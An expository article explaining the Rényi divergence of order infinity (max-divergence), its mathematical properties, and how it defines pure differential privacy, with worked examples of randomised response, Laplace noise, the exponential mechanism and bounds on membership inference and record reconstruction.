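# Rényi divergence of order infinity, pure differential privacy and the stability of learning algorithms

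## What does the Rényi divergence of order infinity measure?

The Rényi divergence of order infinity, or max-divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For two distributions P and Q, it is the logarithm of the largest ratio P(E)/Q(E) over all events E. It is the highest-order member of a family of measures that Alfréd Rényi introduced in 1961, and it is used in data compression, statistics and the study of random processes. In machine learning, pure differential privacy is a data protection standard that uses it to limit how much one person's record can change an algorithm's output. The same limit makes a learning algorithm stable, which affects how well a learned rule works on new data.

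### Why comparing two runs means comparing two distributions

A learning algorithm takes a dataset of n records and produces a hypothesis, which is a rule for answering questions about new cases. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2024) gives a medical example in which each record holds two biological markers and a label for whether the patient has a certain disease, and the hypothesis maps the markers to a diagnosis.

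Many algorithms start from random numbers, visit the records in random order, or add noise on purpose, so two runs on the same records can produce different hypotheses. A randomised algorithm A maps each dataset S to an output distribution A(S) over hypotheses, and each run on S draws one hypothesis from A(S).

Let S' be the dataset obtained from S by replacing one patient's record with another's. Comparing a single hypothesis from each dataset reveals very little, because the algorithm's coin flips alone could account for the difference. The replacement changes the probabilities of the hypotheses, so we compare the distributions A(S) and A(S'). *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) treats this as a problem of evidence. Let P be A(S) and Q be A(S'), with probabilities p and q (or densities, if the hypotheses form a continuum). An observer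 who sees the hypothesis h can use ln(p(h)/q(h)) to judge which dataset produced it. The value is positive if the evidence favours S and negative if it favours S', and its absolute value measures the strength of that evidence. The measures below all summarise the ratio p/q, but differ in how much weight they give to its rare large values. All logarithms are natural.

### Total variation, KL and the Rényi family

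The total variation distance is the largest difference between the two probabilities of the same event:

TV(P, Q) = max over events E of [P(E) − Q(E)].

Total variation (TV) determines how well an observer can tell P from Q after a single draw. If a fair coin decides which distribution the draw comes from, the best possible rule for naming it errs with probability (1 − TV)/2, as Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues note. But total variation depends on differences between probabilities, so a hypothesis that is rare under both distributions adds little to it, even if the hypothesis is much more likely under one than the other. For example, a hypothesis with probability one in a thousand under P and one in a million under Q adds less than 0.001 to the total variation, although observing it favors P by a thousand to one.

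The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) is the average under P of the log-ratio:

D₁(P‖Q) = Σ p ln(p/q).

Here the rare hypothesis contributes 0.001 × ln 1000, or about 0.007. That is more than before, but its rarity still scales it down.

For any order α > 0 other than 1, the Rényi divergence is

Dα(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) · ln Σ p · (p/q)^(α−1),

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous distributions. For α above 1, the formula raises the ratio to a power before averaging, so large ratios count for more as α grows. The logarithm and the factor 1/(α − 1) then bring the result back to the scale of a log-ratio. As α rises to 1 the formula converges to the KL divergence, which is why KL has the name "order 1".

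### Letting the order go to infinity

With finitely many outcomes the limit takes three lines. Let M be the largest value of p/q, and let j be an outcome that attains it. No ratio exceeds M, so the sum Σ p(p/q)^(α−1) is at most M^(α−1). The outcome j alone contributes p(j)·M^(α−1), so the sum is at least that. Taking logarithms and dividing by α − 1 gives

ln M + ln p(j)/(α − 1) ≤ Dα(P‖Q) ≤ ln M.

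As α grows, the term with p(j) shrinks to zero, so the lower and upper bounds meet at ln M. This limit doesn't depend on the probability of the worst outcome, so the rare hypothesis from before makes the divergence at least ln 1000, about 6.9.

Continuous distributions need one refinement, because a density can take any value at all on a set of probability zero without changing the distribution. The essential supremum of p/q deals with this: it is the supremum of the numbers c for which the ratio exceeds c with positive probability under P. For any such c, the set where p/q > c plays the part of the outcome j, and the same argument gives

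D∞(P‖Q) = ln ess sup (p/q).

Van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, derive this formula differently, by dividing the space into finitely many pieces and refining the division. They also prove that the formula equals the logarithm of the largest P(E)/Q(E) over all events E, which is the definition at the start of this section.

The measure is convenient because the largest ratio over events equals the largest ratio over outcomes. With finitely many outcomes, the maximum over events is at least the maximum over outcomes because each outcome is itself an event. Conversely, if p ≤ M·q at every outcome, summing over the outcomes in E gives P(E) ≤ M·Q(E), since grouping outcomes only averages their ratios. For densities, the set where p/q ≥ a serves as the event, and its ratio is at least a. Total variation behaves differently because many small differences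 of the same sign add up when outcomes are combined into an event.

If p ≤ M·q, then the factor M also limits averages. For any nonnegative function f, such as a loss, the average of f under P is at most M times its average under Q. *Simulation of Random Variables under Rényi Divergence Measures of All Orders* (Yu and Tan, 2018) lists this bound and the corresponding lower bound, in which D∞(Q‖P) limits how far the average under P can fall below the average under Q.

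### An example with three hypotheses

Suppose an algorithm chooses among three hypotheses a, b and c. On dataset S it picks them with probabilities P = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and on S' with probabilities Q = (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). The ratios p/q are 1.25 at a, 1.5 at b and 0.5 at c.

| Order α | Dα(P‖Q) | Dα(Q‖P) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (KL) | 0.095 | 0.107 |
| 2 | 0.161 | 0.226 |
| 10 | 0.303 | 0.591 |
| 100 | 0.393 | 0.684 |
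| ∞ | 0.405 | 0.693 |

The Rényi divergence of order infinity from P to Q is ln 1.5, because the largest ratio of P's probability to Q's is 1.5, at hypothesis b. The event "a or b" has probability 0.8 under P and 0.6 under Q, a ratio of 1.33, which lies between the ratios for a and b. The difference between the event's two probabilities, 0.2, is the total variation distance, and it is twice the difference at a or b alone.

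Reversing the arguments changes the divergence. Q gives c twice the probability that P does, so D∞(Q‖P) = ln 2 ≈ 0.693. Every order except 1/2 has this asymmetry, so a guarantee about two datasets has to cover both directions.

### When the value is infinite

If P = (1/2, 1/2) and Q = (1, 0), the second outcome has probability 1/2 under P and 0 under Q. Van Erven and Harremoës define the ratio (1/2)/0 as infinity by convention, so the divergence is infinite at every order from 1 upwards. This convention fits the interpretation of the ratio as evidence, because an observer who sees the second outcome knows for certain that it did not come from Q, and no finite factor expresses certainty. Any positive probability for that outcome under P, even one in a billion, would make the divergence infinite. In this example, swapping P and Q gives a divergence of only ln 2.

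Some published formulas need care on this point. Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, takes the supremum only over outcomes that are possible under Q. Applied literally to this pair, his formula would give ln(1/2), which is negative. The formula is correct when the same outcomes are possible under P and Q, which Mironov later assumes. Steinke also restricts the supremum to events with Q(E) > 0, but adds that the divergence is infinite whenever an event is possible under P but not under Q.

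If a deterministic algorithm returns h on S and a different hypothesis h' on S', each output has probability zero on the other dataset, so the max-divergence is infinite in both directions.

The divergence of order infinity can also be infinite when two distributions allow exactly the same outcomes. For example, if two normal distributions have the same variance σ² but different means μ and μ', the ratio of their densities grows without limit in one tail. Their Rényi divergence of order α is α(μ − μ')²/(2σ²), which is finite at every finite order but grows in proportion to α, so it is infinite at order infinity.

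### Four properties and their proofs

**Growth in the order.** Dα(P‖Q) never decreases as α increases. For 1 < α < β, the function x^((β−1)/(α−1)) is convex, so by Jensen's inequality (a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function)

(Σ p·(p/q)^(α−1))^((β−1)/(α−1)) ≤ Σ p·(p/q)^(β−1).

Taking logarithms and dividing by β − 1 gives Dα ≤ Dβ. The case D₁ ≤ D∞ also follows directly from the definitions, because D₁ is an average log-ratio and D∞ is the largest one. An upper bound on the max-divergence D∞ therefore bounds the divergence of every other order. It also bounds total variation through Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(D₁/2). In the example, this gives a bound of 0.217, while the true value is 0.2.

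**Data processing.** Processing the output cannot increase the divergence. At order infinity, this is because any event about a function g(h) of the hypothesis h is already an event about h, so the maximum runs over only some of the events about h. If the processing uses fresh randomness, the pair of h and the new output still has probability ratio p(h)/q(h), because the conditional probability of the new output given h is the same on both sides and cancels. Discarding h is then a function of the pair, so the first argument applies. In the example, reporting only "c" or "not c" lowers D∞(P‖Q) from 0.405 to ln(0.8/0.6) ≈ 0.288, but leaves D∞(Q‖P) at 0.693 because c attains the maximum in that direction. For finite orders above 1, the proof by van Erven and Harremoës again uses Jensen's inequality, since merging outcomes replaces their ratios with an average.

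Rényi divergence is additive for independent pairs of distributions. At order infinity, the probability ratio for a pair of outcomes is the product of the two separate ratios, and its largest value is the product of their largest values, so the logarithms add. At finite orders, the divergences add because the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages. *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016), which calls the order-infinity divergence max-divergence, states the rule for product distributions in general. Ten independent draws from the example have D∞ = 10 × 0.405 = 4.05. The sequence of ten b's attains this value and has a probability of about six in a million under P.

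Steinke shows that when the second output depends on the first, the divergence of the pair is at most the divergence of the first output plus the largest divergence of the second over all values of the first. At order infinity, this follows from writing the joint ratio as the marginal ratio times the conditional ratio.

**The triangle inequality.** For any three distributions P, Q and R,

D∞(P‖R) ≤ D∞(P‖Q) + D∞(Q‖R),

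because p/r = (p/q)·(q/r), and each factor is at most its own maximum. In a chain of distributions where each step has a max-divergence of at most ε, k steps lead to a total of at most kε.

KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality. For normal distributions with variance 1 and means 0, 1 and 2, the KL divergence is 1/2 for each step but 2 from end to end, twice what the triangle inequality would allow. With k such steps, the sum is k/2 and the end-to-end divergence is k²/2. The argument for order infinity fails here because the log-ratio is averaged under a different distribution at each step. For finite orders α > 1, Steinke proves a weaker inequality in which both divergences on the right-hand side have orders higher than α and one is multiplied by a factor greater than 1.

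Max-divergence is not symmetric, so it is not a metric. The larger of its values in the two directions is a metric, as Yu and Tan state without proof. It is symmetric by construction, it is zero only for identical distributions, and it satisfies the triangle inequality because the argument with p/r works in both directions. Yu and Tan call this metric the logarithmic variation distance because it equals the largest value of |ln P(E) − ln Q(E)| over events, which is total variation with logarithms of probabilities in place of probabilities.

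### Conditioning and coding

In one important case the order makes no difference. Let A be an event with positive probability under Q, and let P be Q conditioned on A. Then p equals q/Q(A) inside A and zero outside it, so every outcome that can occur under P has the same ratio, 1/Q(A). The average of a constant is that constant, whatever the power, and van Erven and Harremoës obtain

Dα(P‖Q) = −ln Q(A) for every α.

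Conditioning the Q of the example on "a or b" gives (2/3, 1/3, 0) and a divergence of −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.511 at every order. Conversely, if the divergence is finite and does not change with the order, P must be a conditional version of Q. The gap between KL and max-divergence therefore indicates how uneven the ratio of P to Q is. Conditioning also gives a scale for max-divergence, on which ln 2 is the change from learning that an event of probability 1/2 has occurred, and 6.93 corresponds to an event of probability 1/1024.

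The max-divergence can also be interpreted in terms of data compression. A good code gives short codewords to common outcomes. If the coder believes outcomes follow Q, the ideal codeword for x is about −log₂ q(x) bits long. If they really follow P, the ideal length would have been −log₂ p(x), so the coder uses log₂(p(x)/q(x)) extra bits on x. The average of this excess under P is the KL divergence in bits, and its maximum is the max-divergence in bits. Van Erven and Harremoës point out that this maximum is known as the worst-case regret of coding with Q rather than P in the literature on minimum description length, an approach to statistics that treats learning as compression. In the example, the coder uses 0.32 extra bits on a, 0.58 extra bits on b and one bit fewer on c, which averages to 0.14 extra bits under P. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues describe the max-divergence as the number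 of extra bits the coder needs "at least", but it is actually the largest number of extra bits needed for any outcome.

The coder may know only that P belongs to some family. The coder then needs a single Q with a small max-divergence from every member. The best choice, known as the Shtarkov distribution, makes q(x) proportional to the highest probability that any member of the family gives to x. Van Erven and Harremoës work this out for the number of successes in two trials with an unknown success rate. The highest attainable probabilities of zero, one and two successes are 1, 1/2 and 1, which sum to 5/2. The best Q is therefore (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), the same Q as in the example above. Its worst-case regret is ln(5/2) ≈ 0.916, and any other Q has a larger regret than this for at least one success rate.

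## How is pure differential privacy expressed through this divergence?

Pure differential privacy puts an upper limit, ε, on the max-divergence between the output distributions that an algorithm produces from two neighbouring datasets. Two datasets are neighbouring if they have the same size n and differ in exactly one record. The definition dates from 2006, when Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, worked out how much random noise a server must add to its answers about a confidential database. In its usual modern form, a randomised algorithm A satisfies pure ε-differential privacy if, for all neighbouring datasets S and S' and every event E,

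P[A(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · P[A(S') ∈ E].

The probabilities come only from the algorithm's randomness. The definition assumes no distribution over datasets, so the inequality must hold for every neighbouring pair, however unusual its records. The factor e^ε is about 1.105 at ε = 0.1 and about 2.72 at ε = 1.

Dwork and colleagues originally worded the definition slightly differently, comparing the probabilities of transcripts, which are complete lists of the questions put to the server and its answers. They required the logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities to lie between −ε and ε for every transcript, and called this property ε-indistinguishability. Michael Schroeder later suggested the name "differential privacy". The inequality over events appears in the journal version of the paper, Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017). For a learning algorithm that publishes one hypothesis and nothing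 else, the hypothesis is the whole transcript.

### The equivalence

Let S and S' be neighbouring datasets, and let P = A(S) and Q = A(S'). Suppose that P(E) ≤ e^ε·Q(E) for every event E. If Q(E) is positive, dividing by it gives P(E)/Q(E) ≤ e^ε. If Q(E) is zero, the inequality implies that P(E) is also zero, and the ratio 0/0 counts as 0 by convention. The ratio is therefore at most e^ε for every event, so D∞(P‖Q) ≤ ε.

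Now suppose that D∞(P‖Q) ≤ ε. Every ratio P(E)/Q(E) is then at most e^ε, and multiplying by Q(E) gives the inequality whenever Q(E) is positive. If Q(E) is zero, P(E) must be zero too, because otherwise the ratio would be infinite. Hence

A satisfies pure ε-differential privacy ⇔ D∞(A(S)‖A(S')) ≤ ε for all neighbouring S and S'.

The 2006 condition on single transcripts is equivalent to the condition on events, since the largest ratio over events equals the largest ratio over outcomes. To check the definition, it is enough to find the largest value of p(h)/q(h) over hypotheses h.

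The definition bounds this asymmetric divergence in both directions, although the formula on the right shows only one. The neighbour relation is symmetric, so a condition on all neighbouring S and S' also applies to D∞(A(S')‖A(S)). Roth (2011) writes out both directions in *Composition Theorems*. In the earlier example with three hypotheses, the two divergences were 0.405 and 0.693, so an algorithm with those output distributions could satisfy the definition at ε = 0.7 but not at ε = 0.5.

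A deterministic algorithm can satisfy the definition at a finite ε only if its output does not depend on its data. Suppose it returns different hypotheses on two datasets of size n. Replacing the records of the first dataset one at a time turns it into the second, so the hypothesis must change at some step. The datasets just before and after that step are neighbours, but the algorithm returns a different hypothesis on each with probability 1, so the max-divergence between the two output distributions is infinite.

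Some sources define neighbours differently. In the journal version, Dwork and colleagues call two datasets neighbouring if one is the other plus one record. Replacing a record then takes a removal and an addition, so an algorithm with parameter ε in that sense has parameter 2ε in the replace-one sense. Dwork (2022) points out in *Differential privacy* that the distinction rarely matters beyond this factor of two.

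### Processing the output

Suppose a hospital trains a diagnostic rule with an ε-differentially private algorithm and publishes it. Other people may round its parameters, apply it to their own patients or combine it with public records. If g stands for any such procedure, with or without randomness of its own, the data-processing property gives

D∞(g(A(S))‖g(A(S'))) ≤ D∞(A(S)‖A(S')) ≤ ε.

No one can weaken the guarantee by applying g to the output, whatever computing power or outside information they have, as long as g has no further access to S.

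### Groups of records

If S and T differ in k records, a chain of k single replacements leads from one to the other. Each step has a max-divergence of at most ε, so the triangle inequality gives

D∞(A(S)‖A(T)) ≤ kε.

If ε = 0.5 and all four records of a family in a medical dataset change, the probability of any event can change by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4. To give a group of k people the protection that ε gives one person, the algorithm has to run with ε/k.

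The same chain limits how small ε can usefully be. Any two datasets of size n differ in at most n records, so their output distributions have a max-divergence of at most nε. If ε is much smaller than 1/n, the output distribution is nearly the same for every dataset, and the output reveals almost nothing about the data. Differential privacy is unusual in this respect, because cryptographers normally want leakage to shrink faster than any power of 1/n.

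Total variation distance would not be an adequate replacement for max-divergence in the definition of pure differential privacy. Dwork and colleagues consider an algorithm that picks one position i at random and publishes i together with the i-th record. Replacing a single record changes the output distribution by only 1/n in total variation, which is 0.0001 for ten thousand people, yet every run discloses somebody's record in full. A limit far below 1/n would exclude this algorithm, but by the triangle inequality it would also make the outputs on any two datasets almost indistinguishable and therefore useless. Under max-divergence, the algorithm is not ε-differentially private for any finite ε, even one large enough for useful learning, because the published record has probability zero on the neighbouring dataset that lacks it, which makes the divergence infinite.

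### Using the same data more than once

Suppose an analyst runs an ε₁-differentially private algorithm on S and uses its output h₁ to choose a second algorithm to run on S, which is ε₂-differentially private whatever h₁ was. By the earlier rule for a second output that depends on the first, the two limits add, so the pair of outputs is (ε₁ + ε₂)-differentially private. By the same argument, the combined output of k algorithms that are each ε-differentially private is kε-differentially private.

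Dwork and colleagues prove a more flexible version in the journal paper. The analyst may choose each algorithm, and even its ε, after seeing all earlier outputs. The server must keep a running total of the ε values and refuse any request that would take the total above a fixed budget. The rule also covers separate datasets with overlapping members. If two hospitals each publish the output of an ε-differentially private algorithm, a patient of both has a guarantee of 2ε.

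Smith (2025) notes in *Advanced Composition* that kε is the best general bound for k runs under pure differential privacy. The divergence is additive, so if a single run attains a max-divergence of ε for some neighbouring pair, k independent runs on that pair have a max-divergence of exactly kε. Slower growth, roughly with the square root of k, is possible only under a relaxed definition.

Composition matters for learning because a typical analysis has several stages that use the same records, such as selecting variables and then fitting a regression to them. Researchers had already connected the stability of learning algorithms with their accuracy on new data, but according to *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015), those earlier notions of stability do not compose, so an analyst who runs several stable algorithms in sequence, choosing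 each based on the previous result, may end up with an unstable procedure.

### Randomised response

The oldest algorithm that fits the definition is a survey technique that Warner published in 1965 for questions about embarrassing or illegal behaviour. Each respondent flips a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, a second flip decides between "yes" and "no", so the reported answer is true with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

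In randomized response, suppose each respondent independently gives their true answer to a yes/no question with probability 3/4 and the opposite answer with probability 1/4. Changing one respondent's true answer changes the probability of each reported answer by a factor of 3, so the max-divergence is ln 3 ≈ 1.10 in both directions. Publishing everyone's answers leaves this value unchanged, because if two datasets differ only in one person's true answer, the factors for all other respondents cancel in the ratio. More generally, giving the true answer with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) makes the max-divergence exactly ε.

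The survey can still be used to estimate how common the behaviour is. If a fraction r of the respondents would truthfully say "yes", the expected fraction of reported "yes" answers is 1/4 + r/2, so subtracting 1/4 and doubling the result gives an unbiased estimate of r. The randomness in the answers makes the error large. With ten thousand respondents, the estimated number of "yes" cases has a standard deviation of about 87.

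### Laplace noise

A server that people trust with their true answers can do much better by computing the exact count and adding noise only once. Dwork and colleagues used the Laplace distribution, whose density at y is

(1/2b)·exp(−|y|/b),

where b is the scale. Suppose the exact statistic is f(S) on one dataset and f(S') on its neighbour. At a published value t, the ratio of the two densities is

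exp((|t − f(S')| − |t − f(S)|)/b) ≤ exp(|f(S) − f(S')|/b).

The bound is exact for every t at or beyond f(S) on the side away from f(S'), so the max-divergence equals |f(S) − f(S')|/b. The largest value of |f(S) − f(S')| over all neighbouring pairs is the sensitivity of f, written Δ. The guarantee is therefore

ε = Δ/b,

the sensitivity divided by the scale. Whoever runs the server chooses ε as a matter of policy, while the sensitivity is a mathematical property of the statistic. To meet a given ε, the server sets b = Δ/ε.

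A count changes by at most 1 when one record changes. At ε = ln 3, the level of the survey above, the noise has scale 0.91 and standard deviation about 1.3, compared with a standard deviation of 87 for randomised response. This error doesn't depend on the number of people, whereas the error of randomised response grows with the square root of that number. An average of n numbers between 0 and 1 has sensitivity 1/n, so an average over a thousand patients at ε = 0.5 needs noise of scale 0.002.

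The method extends to several numbers at once by adding independent Laplace noise of scale b to each. The max-divergence is then the sum of the absolute changes in the numbers, divided by b, because the divergence is additive across independent coordinates. A histogram counts how many records fall into each of d bins. Replacing a record lowers one count by 1 and raises another by 1, so the absolute changes sum to at most 2, however many bins there are. An earlier analysis treated each bin as a separate question and needed noise of order √d in every bin.

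### Choosing a hypothesis: the exponential mechanism

Adding noise makes little sense when the output is one of a list of alternatives. For example, a learning algorithm may have to pick one rule from a finite class, and adding 0.3 to "rule 7" has no meaning. Ligett (2016), in *Exponential Mechanism, Private Data Release*, also mentions problems in which a slight change to the output would ruin its quality.

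*Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (McSherry and Talwar, 2007) introduced the exponential mechanism, which randomises the choice of output itself. McSherry and Talwar wanted to design procedures, such as auctions, in which participants have little reason to lie, and limiting each participant's effect on the outcome achieves that. In its general form, the mechanism picks an output h with probability proportional to exp(ε·u(S, h)/(2Δ)), where u(S, h) scores h on the data S and Δ is the most that one record can change any score.

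For learning, a natural score is minus the number of errors that h makes on the training records. Replacing one record changes the number of errors of any fixed hypothesis by at most 1, so Δ = 1 and h receives the weight

exp(−ε · errors/2).

Each probability is a weight divided by the sum of all weights. When one record changes, every weight changes by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), and so their sum does too. Each probability therefore changes by a factor of at most e^ε, and the max-divergence is at most ε. The exponent contains a 2 because the data affect both the weight and the sum. With Laplace noise, the corresponding integral is 2b whatever the data, so the exponent needs no 2.

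Suppose ε = 1 and the class has two hypotheses, h₁ and h₂. On S, h₁ makes 3 errors and h₂ makes 5. We then replace a record that only h₁ gets right with one that only h₂ gets right, so both hypotheses make 4 errors.

| Hypothesis | Errors on S | Weight | Probability | Errors on S' | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 3 | 0.223 | 0.731 | 4 | 0.135 | 0.5 |
| h₂ | 5 | 0.082 | 0.269 | 4 | 0.135 | 0.5 |

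The ratio of the probabilities under A(S) to those under A(S') is largest at h₁, so D∞(A(S)‖A(S')) = ln(0.731/0.5) ≈ 0.38. The reverse ratio is largest at h₂, so D∞(A(S')‖A(S)) = ln(0.5/0.269) ≈ 0.62. Each weight changed by a factor of e^0.5, which contributes 0.5 to both divergences. The sum of the weights fell from 0.305 to 0.271, a change of 0.12 on the logarithmic scale, which lowers the first divergence to 0.38 and raises the second to 0.62.

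Both values are well below the guaranteed bound of 1, but the divergence can come close to it. If h₁ instead makes 3 errors and h₂ makes 13, and the changed record turns these counts into 4 and 12, the probability of h₂ rises from 0.0067 to 0.0180, and the divergence in that direction is 0.99. The largest ratio occurs at h₂, and it determines the max-divergence even though the mechanism almost never picks h₂.

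The value of ε also determines how strongly the choice depends on the errors. On S, where the two hypotheses make 3 and 5 errors, the mechanism picks the better one with probability 0.525 at ε = 0.1 and 0.99995 at ε = 10. Drawing a hypothesis from exactly these probabilities can be computationally hard when the class is very large.

### Why Gaussian noise fails

Gaussian noise is the usual model of random error in statistics, and its tails fall off much faster than those of Laplace noise. That rapid decay is exactly what makes it incompatible with pure differential privacy. If the server publishes f(S) plus normal noise with variance σ², the log-ratio of the two densities at t is

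ln(p(t)/q(t)) = (f(S) − f(S'))·(t − m)/σ²,

where m is the midpoint between f(S) and f(S'). This is a straight line in t, so the max-divergence is infinite for any shift, however small, and any σ, however large, as in the earlier example of two normal distributions. The Laplace density has |t| in its exponent, and shifting |t| by a fixed amount changes it by at most that amount. The Gaussian density has t², and the effect of a shift on t² grows with t.

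With Gaussian noise, a larger σ makes outputs with a large log-ratio rarer. Suppose that f(S) = 1, f(S') = 0 and σ = 4. The log-ratio exceeds 1 only for published values above 16.5, which have a probability of about 0.00005 on S. With Laplace noise of scale 1, the log-ratio equals its maximum of 1 for every published value above f(S), and such values occur in half of all runs on S. The log-ratio of the Gaussian mechanism is usually far below 1, but the mechanism still fails the definition because of very rare outputs.

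### An allowance for rare events

Approximate (ε, δ)-differential privacy makes room for such outputs by adding a small constant δ to the original inequality. For all neighbouring S and S' and every event E,

P[A(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · P[A(S') ∈ E] + δ.

The corresponding divergence, as Roth defines it, is the δ-approximate max-divergence:

D∞^δ(P‖Q) = max over events E with P(E) ≥ δ of ln[(P(E) − δ)/Q(E)].

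The equivalence proof is almost the same. An event with probability below δ under P satisfies the inequality automatically. For any other event, subtracting δ and dividing by Q(E) shows that the ratio in the formula is at most e^ε. An algorithm is therefore (ε, δ)-differentially private exactly when D∞^δ(A(S)‖A(S')) ≤ ε for all neighbouring pairs, in both directions. Setting δ = 0 gives the ordinary max-divergence. When ε = 0, the condition is only that the total variation distance is at most δ.

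One way to find a valid δ is to collect all outcomes with p > e^ε·q in a set B. Any event E splits into a part inside B, with probability at most P(B), and a part outside B, where the ratio is at most e^ε. So P(E) ≤ e^ε·Q(E) + P(B), and P(B) can serve as δ. The smallest valid δ is lower, because Q also gives B some probability:

δ = P(B) − e^ε·Q(B).

In the Gaussian example at ε = 1, P(B) is 0.00005, as above, and the smallest δ is about 0.000003. In the two-hypothesis example, the pair of datasets satisfies ε = 0.5 with δ = 0.5 − e^0.5 × 0.269 ≈ 0.057, even though the larger of its two divergences is 0.62.

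When δ is positive, checking individual outcomes is no longer enough. Let P be uniform on a thousand hypotheses and Q uniform on a thousand different ones. Each hypothesis has probability at most 0.001 under P, so every individual outcome satisfies the inequality with δ = 0.001. But the event that the hypothesis is one of P's thousand has probability 1 under P and 0 under Q, so one can tell the two distributions apart with certainty from a single draw.

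An algorithm that publishes one randomly chosen record from a dataset of n records satisfies approximate differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n. Mironov therefore gives the standard recommendation that δ be far smaller than 1/n.

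## What does the bound say about the influence of a single record?

A limit on the max-divergence restricts both what a published hypothesis reveals about any one record and how much that record can change the hypothesis's expected loss. Both results follow in a few lines from the inequality p(h) ≤ e^ε·q(h).

### Guessing between two records

Suppose a hospital publishes a hypothesis h, and an observer already knows every training record except Alice's, which he believes is either z or z'. Let S be the dataset with z in Alice's place and S' the dataset with z', and let p and q be the probabilities of the outputs on each. Bayes' rule gives

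P(z | h)/P(z' | h) = [p(h)/q(h)] · [P(z)/P(z')].

Because S and S' are neighbours, the first factor on the right lies between e^(−ε) and e^ε. Seeing h therefore changes the observer's odds by a factor of at most e^ε in either direction. This limit holds for every hypothesis the algorithm can produce, not just on average.

If the observer starts with even odds, his final probability for z lies between 1/(1 + e^ε) and e^ε/(1 + e^ε). His best guess is whichever record is now more probable, so he is right with probability at most

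e^ε/(1 + e^ε),

which is 0.525 at ε = 0.1 and 0.731 at ε = 1. Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk*, apply this to a manager who receives a noisy count of how many employees feel supported. If the manager thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular employee answered "no", a count released at ε = 0.1 can move that figure by only about 2.5 percentage points, even if the manager knows everybody else's answer.

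The converse is also true. If, for every neighbouring pair, no output can move an even prior beyond e^ε/(1 + e^ε), then no ratio p(h)/q(h) exceeds e^ε and the algorithm is ε-differentially private. Kazan and colleagues prove a similar equivalence for whether a person's record is in the data.

With uneven odds the same factor has different effects. At ε = 1, a prior of 1% can rise to 2.7%, and a prior of 90% can rise to 96%. Some critics of differential privacy object that a relative factor is the wrong measure of risk, since people may not mind a tripling of a tiny probability but may mind a small increase in one that is already large. Kazan and colleagues answer with a limit on the absolute change. Whatever the prior, the probability moves by at most

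(e^(ε/2) − 1)/(e^(ε/2) + 1),

which is 0.025 at ε = 0.1 and 0.245 at ε = 1. The largest rise at ε = 1 takes a prior of 0.378 to 0.622.

The two-record limit also covers membership inference, where an attacker tries to determine whether a given person's record was in the training data. Under the replace-one definition, the attacker compares the dataset containing Alice's record with the same dataset containing a known substitute. According to *On the Query Complexity of Training Data Reconstruction in Private Learning* (Mukherjee and Lokam, 2023), values of ε between 2 and 4 are considered sufficiently private in most practical deployments. At those values, the limit on the attacker's accuracy is 0.88 to 0.98, so the definition guarantees very little protection against membership inference, although a real attack may be much less accurate than the limit.

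### Reconstructing a record from many candidates

An attacker who wants to recover Alice's whole record usually has far more than two candidates. Let P_z(h) be the probability of h when her record is z. The overall probability of h is the average of P_z'(h) over the attacker's prior, and each term in that average is at least e^(−ε)·P_z(h). By Bayes' rule,

P(z | h) = P(z) · P_z(h)/(average of P_z'(h)) ≤ e^ε · P(z).

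Seeing h can raise the probability that Alice's record has any particular value by at most a factor of e^ε. Let κ be the success rate of the best blind guess, meaning the highest prior probability that a single guess falls within a chosen error of Alice's record. Summing the first bound over all records within that error shows that an attacker who sees h succeeds with probability at most e^ε·κ.

*Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (2022) derives this limit from a family of bounds, one for each order α. If the Rényi divergence of order α between the output distributions on neighbouring datasets is at most ε, the attacker's success rate is at most (κe^ε)^((α−1)/α). As α goes to infinity, the exponent rises to 1 and the bound becomes κe^ε.

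When there are k equally likely candidates, a slightly sharper limit is available. Each of the other k − 1 candidates gives h at least e^(−ε) times the probability that z does, so

P(z | h) ≤ e^ε/(e^ε + k − 1).

Setting k = 2 gives the earlier limit. If the attacker knows everything about Alice except her birthday, and all 365 days are equally likely, his chance of guessing it correctly at ε = 1 is at most 0.74%, compared with 0.27% for a random guess.

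The limit depends heavily on how likely a blind guess is to succeed. Suppose a record is a point in the 100-dimensional unit ball, and the attacker knows only that every location is equally likely. A blind guess lands within distance 1/2 of the truth with probability 2^(−100), or about 8 × 10^(−31). At ε = 10, the limit on the attacker's chance of getting that close is about 2 × 10^(−26), while the limit for guessing between two records is 0.99995. An ε too large to protect the answer to a yes/no question can therefore still rule out recovering a detailed record when the attacker starts with little information about it.

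But κ describes the most guessable record in the prior, and *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (2025) points out that this may be very different from the record an attack actually recovers. If half of all patients have an identical blank record, κ is at least 1/2 and the limit e^ε·κ exceeds 1 at ε = 1, so even an attack that often recovered rare, detailed records would not violate it. Pure differential privacy also bounds each record separately. At ε = 1, a record with a prior probability of one in a million can rise to at most about 2.7 in a million.

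Suppose a reconstruction attacker begins with odds of e^ε to 1 in favour of z', which at ε = 1 is a belief of 73%. His best blind guess, made without seeing the output h, is z'. Under ε-differential privacy, no output can push the odds past even, so seeing h never gives him a reason to change his guess. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* proves the converse, that if no attack beats the blind guess for any pair of records with these odds, the algorithm is ε-differentially private.

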